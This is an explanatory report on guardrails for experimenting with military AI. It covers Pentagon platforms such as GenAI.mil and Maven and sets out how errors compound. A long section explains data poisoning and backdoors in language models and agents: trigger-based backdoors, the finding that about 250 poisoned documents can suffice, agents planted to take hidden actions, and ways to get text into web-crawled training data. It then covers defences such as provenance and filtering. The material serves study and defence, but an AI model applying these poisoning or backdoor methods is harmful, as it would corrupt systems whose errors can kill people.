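# Guardrails for experimenting with military AI when errors can kill

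## What military AI is used for and what a guardrail is

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence, plan operations, write documents and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Most of it depends on machine learning. For example, engineers give a program thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and tractors, and it finds a rule that fits them, so the engineers don't have to write one themselves. The resulting model can process drone footage or paperwork far faster than people can. It can also make errors its builders did not foresee, and armed forces often use models while they are still learning when those errors occur.

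A guardrail is a limit on an AI system's input data, on what the system may do, or on what people rely on it for, with someone responsible for enforcing the limit. A warning on a screen is therefore not a guardrail unless someone has the job of acting when users ignore it. Most of the public record on military AI and its guardrails comes from the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since late 2025.

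### What the systems produce

An image classifier takes in a picture and puts out a label, usually with a score: "vehicle, 0.93". The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began with this in 2017. Cameron Stanley (2026), in a *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, recalled that analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers wanted models to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. (Stanley heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, which took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.)

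Decision-support systems recommend, rank or summarise for a person who decides. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now combines drone video, intercepted signals and commercial data in one display, and Stanley counted more than 50,000 users in May 2026. Other systems deal with supply rather than targets. These systems produce a ranked list, and a person may never look at the items far down it.

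Language-model assistants produce text. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further to answer requests. It writes just as fluently when the content is false as when it is true. An agent is a language model that can also act through software tools, for example by searching a database, filling in a form or sending a message, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads them. Agents are moving towards combat work. CDAO's website lists a project with US Indo-Pacific Command that is to deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year".

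Some weapons select and attack targets after a person has switched them on. Stanley described Swarm Forge, a project with less autonomy, as a "semi-autonomous" drone swarm still in testing. In Pentagon usage, semi-autonomous means that an operator selects the targets.

In practice, these systems use one another's outputs. A classifier's label can go into a ranking, and the ranking into an assistant's summary for a commander. If four steps in a chain are each independently right 95 per cent of the time, and no step corrects an earlier error, the whole chain is right only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

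### Training, fine-tuning, retrieval and use

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output. For a classifier, each example is a picture xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The training program compares the model's output f(xᵢ; w) with the label and adjusts the weights w, over and over, to shrink the average loss, a measure of how far off the outputs are:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

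Because that expression has no term for what the picture shows, the procedure fits the weights to the label even if a photograph of a school bus is labelled "missile launcher". Whoever supplies the pictures or the labels therefore influences what the model learns, carelessly or deliberately. With a language model, the "label" is the next word in a text. Much of that text comes from the internet, so anyone who can publish a web page could supply some of it.

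Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of examples to fit a general model to a particular job. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon plans regional computing centres for this, where models could learn the equipment found in the Indo-Pacific or the dialects in intercepted Middle Eastern communications. With fewer examples (a small n in the formula), each one, including any bad one, has more effect on the model.

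Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and pastes the closest matches into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The collection might be files a user uploads, the open web, or an official library. CDAO (2026), for example, announced in June that it was moving the data of its policy search engine, GAMECHANGER, into the Pentagon's language-model platform. Retrieval gives a model facts it never learned in training, but an answer drawn from a superseded regulation will be out of date. Retrieving a hostile web page can also expose the model to prompt injection, which is text that causes a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

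Errors also arise during use. A classifier trained on summer images may mislabel snowy ones, or an enemy may paint a truck to fool it. A tired person reading its output may mistake a guess for a finding.

### Accident, bad data and attack

Suppose an AI assistant tells an analyst that a building is a vehicle depot, when it has been a clinic for six years. The analyst would see the same report whether the model had mixed up two neighbouring entries in correct records, the record was out of date, or someone had deliberately altered it to make the clinic look like a depot.

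Accidents and stale records cause errors at some rate across ordinary cases, so testers can estimate that rate from a random sample. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. But an attacker can target a single building, and a random sample will probably miss the change. If the attacker has changed one record in a database of 200,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. More accurate models and fresher records help with accidents and stale records, but do little against someone who can write to the database after the update.

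Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, noted in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that Chinese campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have succeeded by using credentials stolen from legitimate users. Such hackers could target AI systems inside the Pentagon, or the companies that train them, to change the systems' output. Eoyang was equally worried about authorised users, such as a disgruntled service member who asks an AI tool how to get around security.

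### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), promised that the platform "unleashes experimentation". The Pentagon invited its whole workforce of some three million service members, civilians and contractors to use it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Officials had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but it stayed off the platform after a dispute over usage limits.

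Users choose which model to use. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Pentagon's news service, welcomed the chance of "a first, second and third opinion". That somewhat overstates the benefit, because the three models learned from much of the same public text and can make the same error. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

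The Pentagon has adopted generative AI very quickly. About 80,000 of its staff used it before GenAI.mil existed, and the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported a million users within two months of the platform's launch. On 22 September 2026, a senior official put the total at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom used the platform "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure. The platform cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so one of these counts is wrong, out of date or a count of something else.

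Depth of use is harder to judge. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by late May. That is roughly 44 prompts per user, or about two a week since launch, which looks more like people trying a tool than depending on it. Stanley testified in May that the platform had 1.2 million users and that a little over 30,000 people had been trained, or about one in forty. Staff had also built agents on the platform. Harper cited an official count of 100,000 from earlier in the year, but Stanley's figure in May was 60,000 "deployed". The gap may come from agents that were built but are not being used.

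The platform may handle controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is not for release. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. At launch, staff also needed an access card and a connection to the unclassified network, and a green banner showed what they could share (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). These guardrails address who can access the data. An Impact Level rating is not evidence that an answer is correct, and the site relied on a reminder to double-check everything to catch errors.

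The limits on data are also about to change. Harper reported that the Pentagon intends to put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top-secret networks as well. Even on unclassified networks, checking documents one at a time leaves a gap. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an essay by Michael Aaron Cody for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Pentagon officials who warned that a model could combine unclassified items from its training data into something classified.

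### From experiment to fielding

An experiment is run to answer a question, and nobody outside it depends on the output. A pilot puts a tool into real work for a limited group and a limited time, with a decision due at the end. Fielding means giving a system to units for real operations, where plans and people come to depend on it.

GenAI.mil does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The announcement that promised experimentation also called the tools "secure for operational use", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". An official who spoke to Vincent in August grouped the stages together, saying the department can "experiment, iterate, and deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt". Cody judged that GenAI.mil was no longer "a small test".

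A tool can move from one stage to another without anyone deciding that it should. Imagine a logistics officer who tests an AI assistant by having it summarize last year's supply reports. It does well, so the officer uses it for this week's. Colleagues copy the method and stop using the old template. Then somebody pastes one of the summaries into a briefing for an operation, and the planners assume it is ordinary staff work. Each step was sensible, but nobody asked whether the assistant was good enough for planning an operation.

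Something like this may already be happening. The Pentagon's release on ChatGPT listed planning, policy, logistics and administration as its uses. Yet Stanley told Congress in May that agents on GenAI.mil were replacing static manuals and giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", which governs whom and what soldiers may attack. Lopez reported in 2025 that when a user asked the newly launched Gemini how it could help the department, its answer included analysing satellite images. A busy user might well act on that answer, even though a model's description of itself is not a test result.

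Maven followed a longer version of the same path. It started as a classifier for drone video and, by Stanley's account, had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the 2026 campaign against Iran. In the same testimony, he said its conversion into a program of record, a formally managed and funded acquisition programme, was still under way. US forces therefore relied on Maven in war before it had that formal status, though it may still have been tested and approved, since commanders can authorise a system by other routes. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer "whether it works". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes him as saying in November, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." Later that month, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven programme, according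 to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

The US Army's plan for autonomous units looks more like a proper experiment. According to an October announcement republished by Soldier Systems (2026), each of the Army's five corps will test equipment, evaluate tactics and make recommendations. For instance, one will try an autonomous artillery battery and another a company that clears obstacles. The Army would scale up afterwards. The announcement includes no criteria for failure.

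### The same error in a memo and in a strike list

If an AI assistant labels a clinic as a depot in a strike list, the mistake can kill patients. If it made the same mistake in a memo on regional infrastructure, a colleague or reader could point it out and the author could send a correction.

Expected harm is N × e × (1 − c) × h, where N is the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, c the share of errors that someone catches in time, and h the harm from each error that gets through. If a system produces 13,000 outputs, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, then 13 of the 130 errors get through. (Both rates are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Maven or any other system.) Depending on what the system is used for, those errors could be 13 memos that need correcting or 13 strikes on the wrong building.

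The catch rate would probably change too. A memo may sit with editors for days, and its author can still correct it after it goes out. Stanley credited Maven and its companion data platform with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If haste cut the catch rate from nine in ten to five in ten, 65 errors would get through instead of 13, even with the same model. Judging whether a tool is ready therefore requires knowing what it is for and how much time people will have to check its output, as well as how accurate it is.

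### Guardrails and company limits

The word "guardrail" often refers to limits that AI companies set themselves. A company can forbid certain uses in its contract and train its model to refuse certain requests. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reported that, for GenAI.mil, OpenAI promised to keep the military's data inside the government environment and not use it to train its public models. The safeguards were designed to support "all lawful uses", according to the same report.

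Limits of this kind determine which purposes a company will serve. The guardrails in this report are the armed forces' own, and concern whether a system is reliable enough for a purpose they have already chosen. Neither kind replaces the other, since a model with no usage restrictions can still mistake a clinic for a depot. Eoyang accepted that a commercial model's protections against helping users kill people make little sense in an army, but warned that removing them without suitable replacements could have severe consequences. She also argued that guardrails have to vary with the mission, from business systems to command and control, and that many will be matters of policy or behaviour rather than technology.

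Military guardrails fall into six families, and any of them might have kept the clinic off the strike list:

- Data controls would record who last changed the building's entry and when, and keep stale entries away from the assistant.
- Testing would measure, before fielding, how often the assistant repeats an outdated record.
- Staging would confine it to past cases, and then to work alongside human analysts, until its error rate was known.
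- Limits in use would stop its text from passing into targeting software without a second source.
- Human review would give an analyst recent imagery of the building and enough time to look at it.
- Rules on authority would name the person who may approve the assistant for targeting, waive one of the other guardrails when time is short, or switch the system off.

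## How poisoned data changes what a model does

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the examples a model learns from, so the error ends up in the model's weights. Correcting the examples afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the model. This makes poisoning harder to undo than a change to a database record. An intruder could mislabel a clinic as a depot in a database, but the next correct update would fix it.

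Suppose a developer has a clean training set D of n labelled examples and wants the weights w = Train(D), where Train is the developer's ordinary training procedure. An attacker adds or alters at most B examples, which turns D into D′. The developer doesn't notice, runs the same procedure and gets the weights w′ = Train(D′) instead. The attack succeeds if a model with the weights w′ serves the attacker's aim. *Diversity Matters* (2026) expresses the attacker's budget, B, as a share r of the training set, so that B = rn, rounded down.

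In data poisoning, the attacker alters only data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks by someone who controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Poisoned data can cause general degradation, in which the model makes more mistakes on everything. It can also cause a targeted error, in which the model goes wrong about one chosen kind of input and works normally otherwise. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. If τ(x) is the input x with the trigger added, a backdoored model gives the right answer for x and the attacker's answer for τ(x). Fendley and colleagues trace backdoors in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally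 placed stickers on stop signs in training pictures so that the model would misread signs with stickers.

A very simple program shows how much poisoning each aim requires. It sorts photographs of fruit into apples and pears based only on whether the outline is round or long, whether the skin is smooth or russet (rough and brown), and whether there is a blue sticker. For each combination of these features, it counts the labels in its training set and outputs the more common one. The training set has 1,000 photographs, and none of the fruit has a sticker.

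| Combination | Labelled apple | Labelled pear |
|---|---|---|
| Round, smooth | 480 | 10 |
| Long, smooth | 10 | 470 |
| Round, russet | 20 | 0 |
| Long, russet | 0 | 10 |

On 1,000 new photographs in the same proportions, the program gets 980 right, or 98 per cent.

The attacker can degrade the program by relabelling 236 of the smooth round apples as pears. The row for smooth round fruit then holds 244 apples and 246 pears, so the program labels every smooth round fruit a pear. Its accuracy falls to 51 per cent, which anyone who tests it will notice.

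A targeted error against russet apples requires only 11 changed labels, because 11 is a majority of the 20 russet apples in the data. The program then calls every russet apple a pear. Its overall accuracy falls to 96 per cent, which a tester might well accept.

The attacker creates a backdoor by adding five photographs of smooth round apples with blue stickers, labelled "pear", to the training data. No clean photograph belongs in that row, so these five alone determine its label, and the program will call any smooth round apple with a blue sticker a pear. Ordinary test photographs have no stickers, so the new row doesn't affect them and accuracy on them is still exactly 98 per cent. A larger test of the same kind would give the same result.

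A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so poisoned data could in principle also disturb its answers to clean inputs. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated the size of this effect for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. To a first approximation, the poison makes the neuron slightly better at one class and slightly worse at the other, and the two effects cancel. The remaining loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square of the poisoned share of the data. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, the loss is therefore on the order of one in 10,000, give or take a constant factor.

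Experiments on real images show a similar pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested small pictures of digits and clothing, and backdoors worked on at least 96.7 per cent of images containing the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, in a model with a fifth of its training data poisoned. Flipped labels, by contrast, visibly lowered ordinary performance. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found no meaningful difference in a standard test report between clean and backdoored versions of an adapter, a small add-on that fits a language model to a task.

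How much a language model degrades overall depends on the share of its training data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted growing shares of the training text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. Damaging a model's answers on a narrow subject can take much less poisoned data. A survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2026), mentions attacks that degraded a medical model's answers by poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of its tokens (words or pieces of words). A rare medical topic may have few clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones.

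### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

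The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount for a given computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

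The poisoned data was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers gave the finished models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

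The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German. They continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures in which 0.1 to 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The attack's success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

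The result also held for fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 per cent success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

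The required number of poisoned examples was near-constant, rising only slightly as the dataset grew. In a formula the team fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, the dataset's size. By this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger would need about a sixth more poisoned examples for 80 per cent success, though the team warns that other formulas could fit as well. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect, moving the required number from 20 to 90.

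The researchers acknowledge that they planted only a few simple behaviours and do not know whether complicated ones need more data. They also did not demonstrate a backdoor that survives the later training a commercial model goes through. In their own trials, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, but those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a real defender usually wouldn't know what to target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model was much smaller than frontier systems, and that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

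### Why a count differs from a percentage

If an attack needed 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, an attacker using documents of the same length as in the study would have to plant about 7,000 to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest. If 250 documents are enough for both, the attacker needs no more documents for the largest model, but the defender has over twenty times as much text to search.

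The fruit sorter shows why clean data may offer so little protection. If it had a hundred times as many clean photographs, the attacker would have to relabel 23,501 apples to degrade it, or 1,001 to cause the error with russet apples. But the row for smooth round fruit with stickers would still contain five pears and no apples, because the clean photographs don't include the trigger. They therefore provide no evidence against the false rule.

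Another reason applies to neural networks. The training program adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so a poisoned document's effect is diluted only by the rest of its batch, not by the whole dataset. Adding clean data adds more batches but doesn't reduce the weight change the poisoned document causes. Later clean batches can wear away the false rule, and Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly.

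Seddik and Seddik's theory partly supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though a smaller share still requires a stronger, more visible trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 100, a simple linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, needs one only about three times as strong.

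### Tests of the finding in 2026

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct replication. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the researchers planted a hidden action in an agent, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But it needed several hundred, whereas Souly and colleagues had needed dozens to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch language. The required number evidently varies with the behaviour and the training set-up, so defenders cannot treat 250 as a safety threshold in other settings.

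*PoisonForge* (2026) tested whether larger models resist poisoning better. It fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using ten poisoned examples that made up 1 per cent of the training set. The attacks succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on average, and success had no consistent relationship to model size. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the originals. Because the training set was always the same size, the experiment did not test whether adding clean data would weaken the attacks.

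In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues examined whether a backdoor can survive later training and whether it can control actions as well as text, two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained three models on it, and then turned each into an agent using only clean data. The backdoor was designed to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. With the most effective version, the 0.6-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13 per cent of triggered prompts. The figure was 52 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 93 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model.

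So an action backdoor can survive clean training, and in these models it was stronger in the larger ones. It also took many poisoned documents. With a different trigger, reducing the poison to 2,500 documents cut the success rate in the largest model from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent, even though 2,500 is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single training run, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that harder behaviours require more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

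Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with size. Their poison had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The two results may be compatible. A preference between companies affects ordinary answers, so clean fine-tuning can change it, but the same training leaves a response to a trigger unchanged if the trigger never appears in the data. Nobody has tested that explanation by planting both behaviours in the same models.

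In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that extra clean data can help an attacker, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that it barely hinders one. In one experiment, Clarke's team trained a small network on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled only 9.8 per cent of them "7". When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

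The fruit sorter could not behave like this because it has a separate row for stickers from the start. A neural network has to learn which feature goes with the label. In the first training set, every digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could associate the label with the digit's shape. The clean pictures ruled out the shape and left the patch as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples containing the name Michael never answered in German. A model trained on those examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones of the same kind gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael. The effect occurs only when the clean data closely resembles the poison. Still, an inspector who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then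 add the batch to clean data that triggers the effect.

### How poison could reach a military model

The commercial models on GenAI.mil were trained partly on web text that the Pentagon did not collect. To test whether a stranger could insert text into such data, Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on about 182,000 web pages and simulated planting text in them, without posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. Of the planted comments, 72 per cent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the quality filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. Placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Planting text in advertisements would not work, because advertisement text never reached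 the dataset. Image collections are also vulnerable. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01 per cent of a public set of 400 million web images could cost about $60.

Armed forces can also download a model and run it on their own computers, which keeps their questions private but exposes them to any hidden behavior the publisher built in. Pallakonda and colleagues acted as a dishonest publisher and built agents that did the work users asked for but, under a chosen condition, also took an action that their replies never mentioned. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish these agents from ones without the hidden behavior. *SoK* (2025) lists malicious training code and direct changes to the weights as other ways to plant a backdoor, so a downloaded model can be compromised even without poisoned data.

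Contractors who label pictures or write example answers have a more direct route into the training data. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate the firms that employ them, but that researchers have studied this possibility less than web poisoning. A dishonest labeller would not always need to write a false label. In the clean-label attacks that Fendley and colleagues describe, every label looks correct to a human checker and the manipulation is in the example itself.

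Fine-tuning on operational data uses fewer examples, and many of them come from the enemy. For example, the Pentagon plans to fine-tune models on intercepted communications, but people who suspect that someone is listening can choose what they say. Modern models also go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats each round's dataset as a separate target.

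An enemy can influence a model through its sensor data without access to any computer. For as long as it knows that drones are filming, an army could paint a white square on the roofs of its supply trucks but never on its missile carriers. Even if analysts labeled every picture correctly, a classifier trained on the footage might learn that a white square means a truck. The army could then paint squares on the missile carriers to pass them off as trucks. This remains conjecture. In the backdoor experiments described above, the researchers edited the datasets directly, which is much easier than staging scenes that have to work despite changes in weather and camera angle, and whichever pictures analysts choose.

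Retraining on recent data keeps a model up to date, but it gives the enemy repeated chances to influence the model and leaves less time to check the data. Retraining can also help the defender. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. But work by Clarke and colleagues suggests that fresh data is not a reliable cure, because a later batch of clean footage could supply the contrast that an earlier poisoned batch lacked.

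### What armed forces have reported

The US Army has publicly described poisoning as a threat to prepare for. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reported an April 2024 speech by Jennifer Swanson, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software. "I don't think our data is poisoned now," she said, but she also said that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". The second claim seems to stretch the word to cover rumours and errors that such models pick up without anyone planting them.

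Swanson was more worried about the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions, particularly if they continue to learn in the field. That December, in *The Calculus of Caution*, an article for the Army's acquisition magazine, Swanson (2024) gave the hypothetical example of a semi-autonomous drone whose communications the enemy has jammed. The drone has to rely on its internal data to navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage, so corrupted data could be catastrophic. She also argued that military AI draws on many separate sources, each of which is another place to insert bad data. The article describes no actual attack.

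The laboratory evidence for backdoors is strong, but the sources cited here offer only warnings about military systems. None of the experiments above involved a fielded military system, and Swanson named no system that an enemy had poisoned. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A working backdoor leaves ordinary results almost unchanged, so its victims may not know about it, and an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

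## Keeping training data and models trustworthy

Because a backdoor can leave ordinary test results unchanged, defenders need more than ordinary tests. They can also check where the training data came from, filter it, use training methods that limit the damage from poisoned data, or inspect the finished model.

### Provenance

Provenance is a checkable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US civilian cyber agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary. In CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agencies only "encouraged" defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

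The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same hash. A developer who recorded the hash when the picture arrived can recalculate it before training and discard the picture if the two hashes differ. But an intruder who can replace the picture may be able to replace the recorded hash too.

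A digital signature closes that gap. The person responsible for the data uses a private key, which is a secret number, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making one requires the private key. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the revision. They also recommend a custody log where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed. If an engineer crops a picture and keeps the result, the cropped version becomes a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database.

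Hashes work well against one common attack on web data. Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, a stranger can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. If the list's curator published a hash for each picture, anyone who downloads the collection can detect the swap. Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, which releases copies of its pages at known times twice a month. An attacker can edit a page just before Wikipedia copies it, so the hash will match the poisoned version. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them.

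A valid signature shows that data has not changed since someone signed it, but the data may already have been wrong. A dishonest labeller can sign false labels. If an enemy paints its trucks to mislead a classifier, the drone footage of them will carry a valid signature. Signatures still help, because investigators who catch the labeller can use the log to find everything that person signed, remove it and retrain the model.

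Access controls reduce the number of people who could poison training data. The agencies recommend them in general terms, but for poisoning, the important distinction is between permission to read data and permission to change it. An analyst who studies 100,000 labelled pictures never needs to change one, and neither does the program that trains on them. A labeller needs to write labels but not alter pictures. If a second person must approve every change, an attacker with one stolen account can't poison the data alone.

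### Signatures after the NSA's December warning

Most digital signatures use older algorithms, RSA or elliptic curves. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. AI companies had privately reported discoveries that weaken some current cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that new purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January. The NSA's announcement did not name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably the weak ones and that the attack doesn't need a quantum computer.

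An attacker who can work out a private key from the public one can alter a training dataset, sign it in the owner's name and pass every check. The attacker could also backdate the forgery, which would cast doubt on genuine signatures made before the algorithm was broken. Owners of old archives therefore need to sign them again with a newer algorithm while the existing signatures can still be trusted.

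Some equipment will be hard to convert to post-quantum signatures. According to gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA advises giving priority to signatures built into firmware and hardware, which owners may be unable to update after purchase. A drone camera that signs its own footage could have this problem. Civilian agencies have longer, until 31 December 2031, to adopt post-quantum signatures on their most important systems, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*.

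Post-quantum algorithms may also become insecure. Otto reported that Anthropic had found a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a leading post-quantum signature standard, though it does not break the standard in practice. A provenance system should therefore let its owners change algorithms without rebuilding the rest.

### Filtering, and why good poison passes

Before training, developers filter out examples that look wrong. A simple outlier filter measures a few properties of each example, such as a picture's average brightness or how predictable a text is to a language model, and flags any example whose values are far from the rest. It would probably have caught the poisoned documents in the 250-document study, because each contained a run of random tokens.

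Deduplication removes repeated examples. Developers can find identical copies by comparing hashes and near-copies by fuzzy matching, which measures how much two files overlap. Deduplication would cut 250 copies of a poisoned document to one, so the attacker would have to write 250 different documents. For web data, the NSA and its partners also suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. A developer who wants both protections has to count the websites where each pair appears before deleting the copies.

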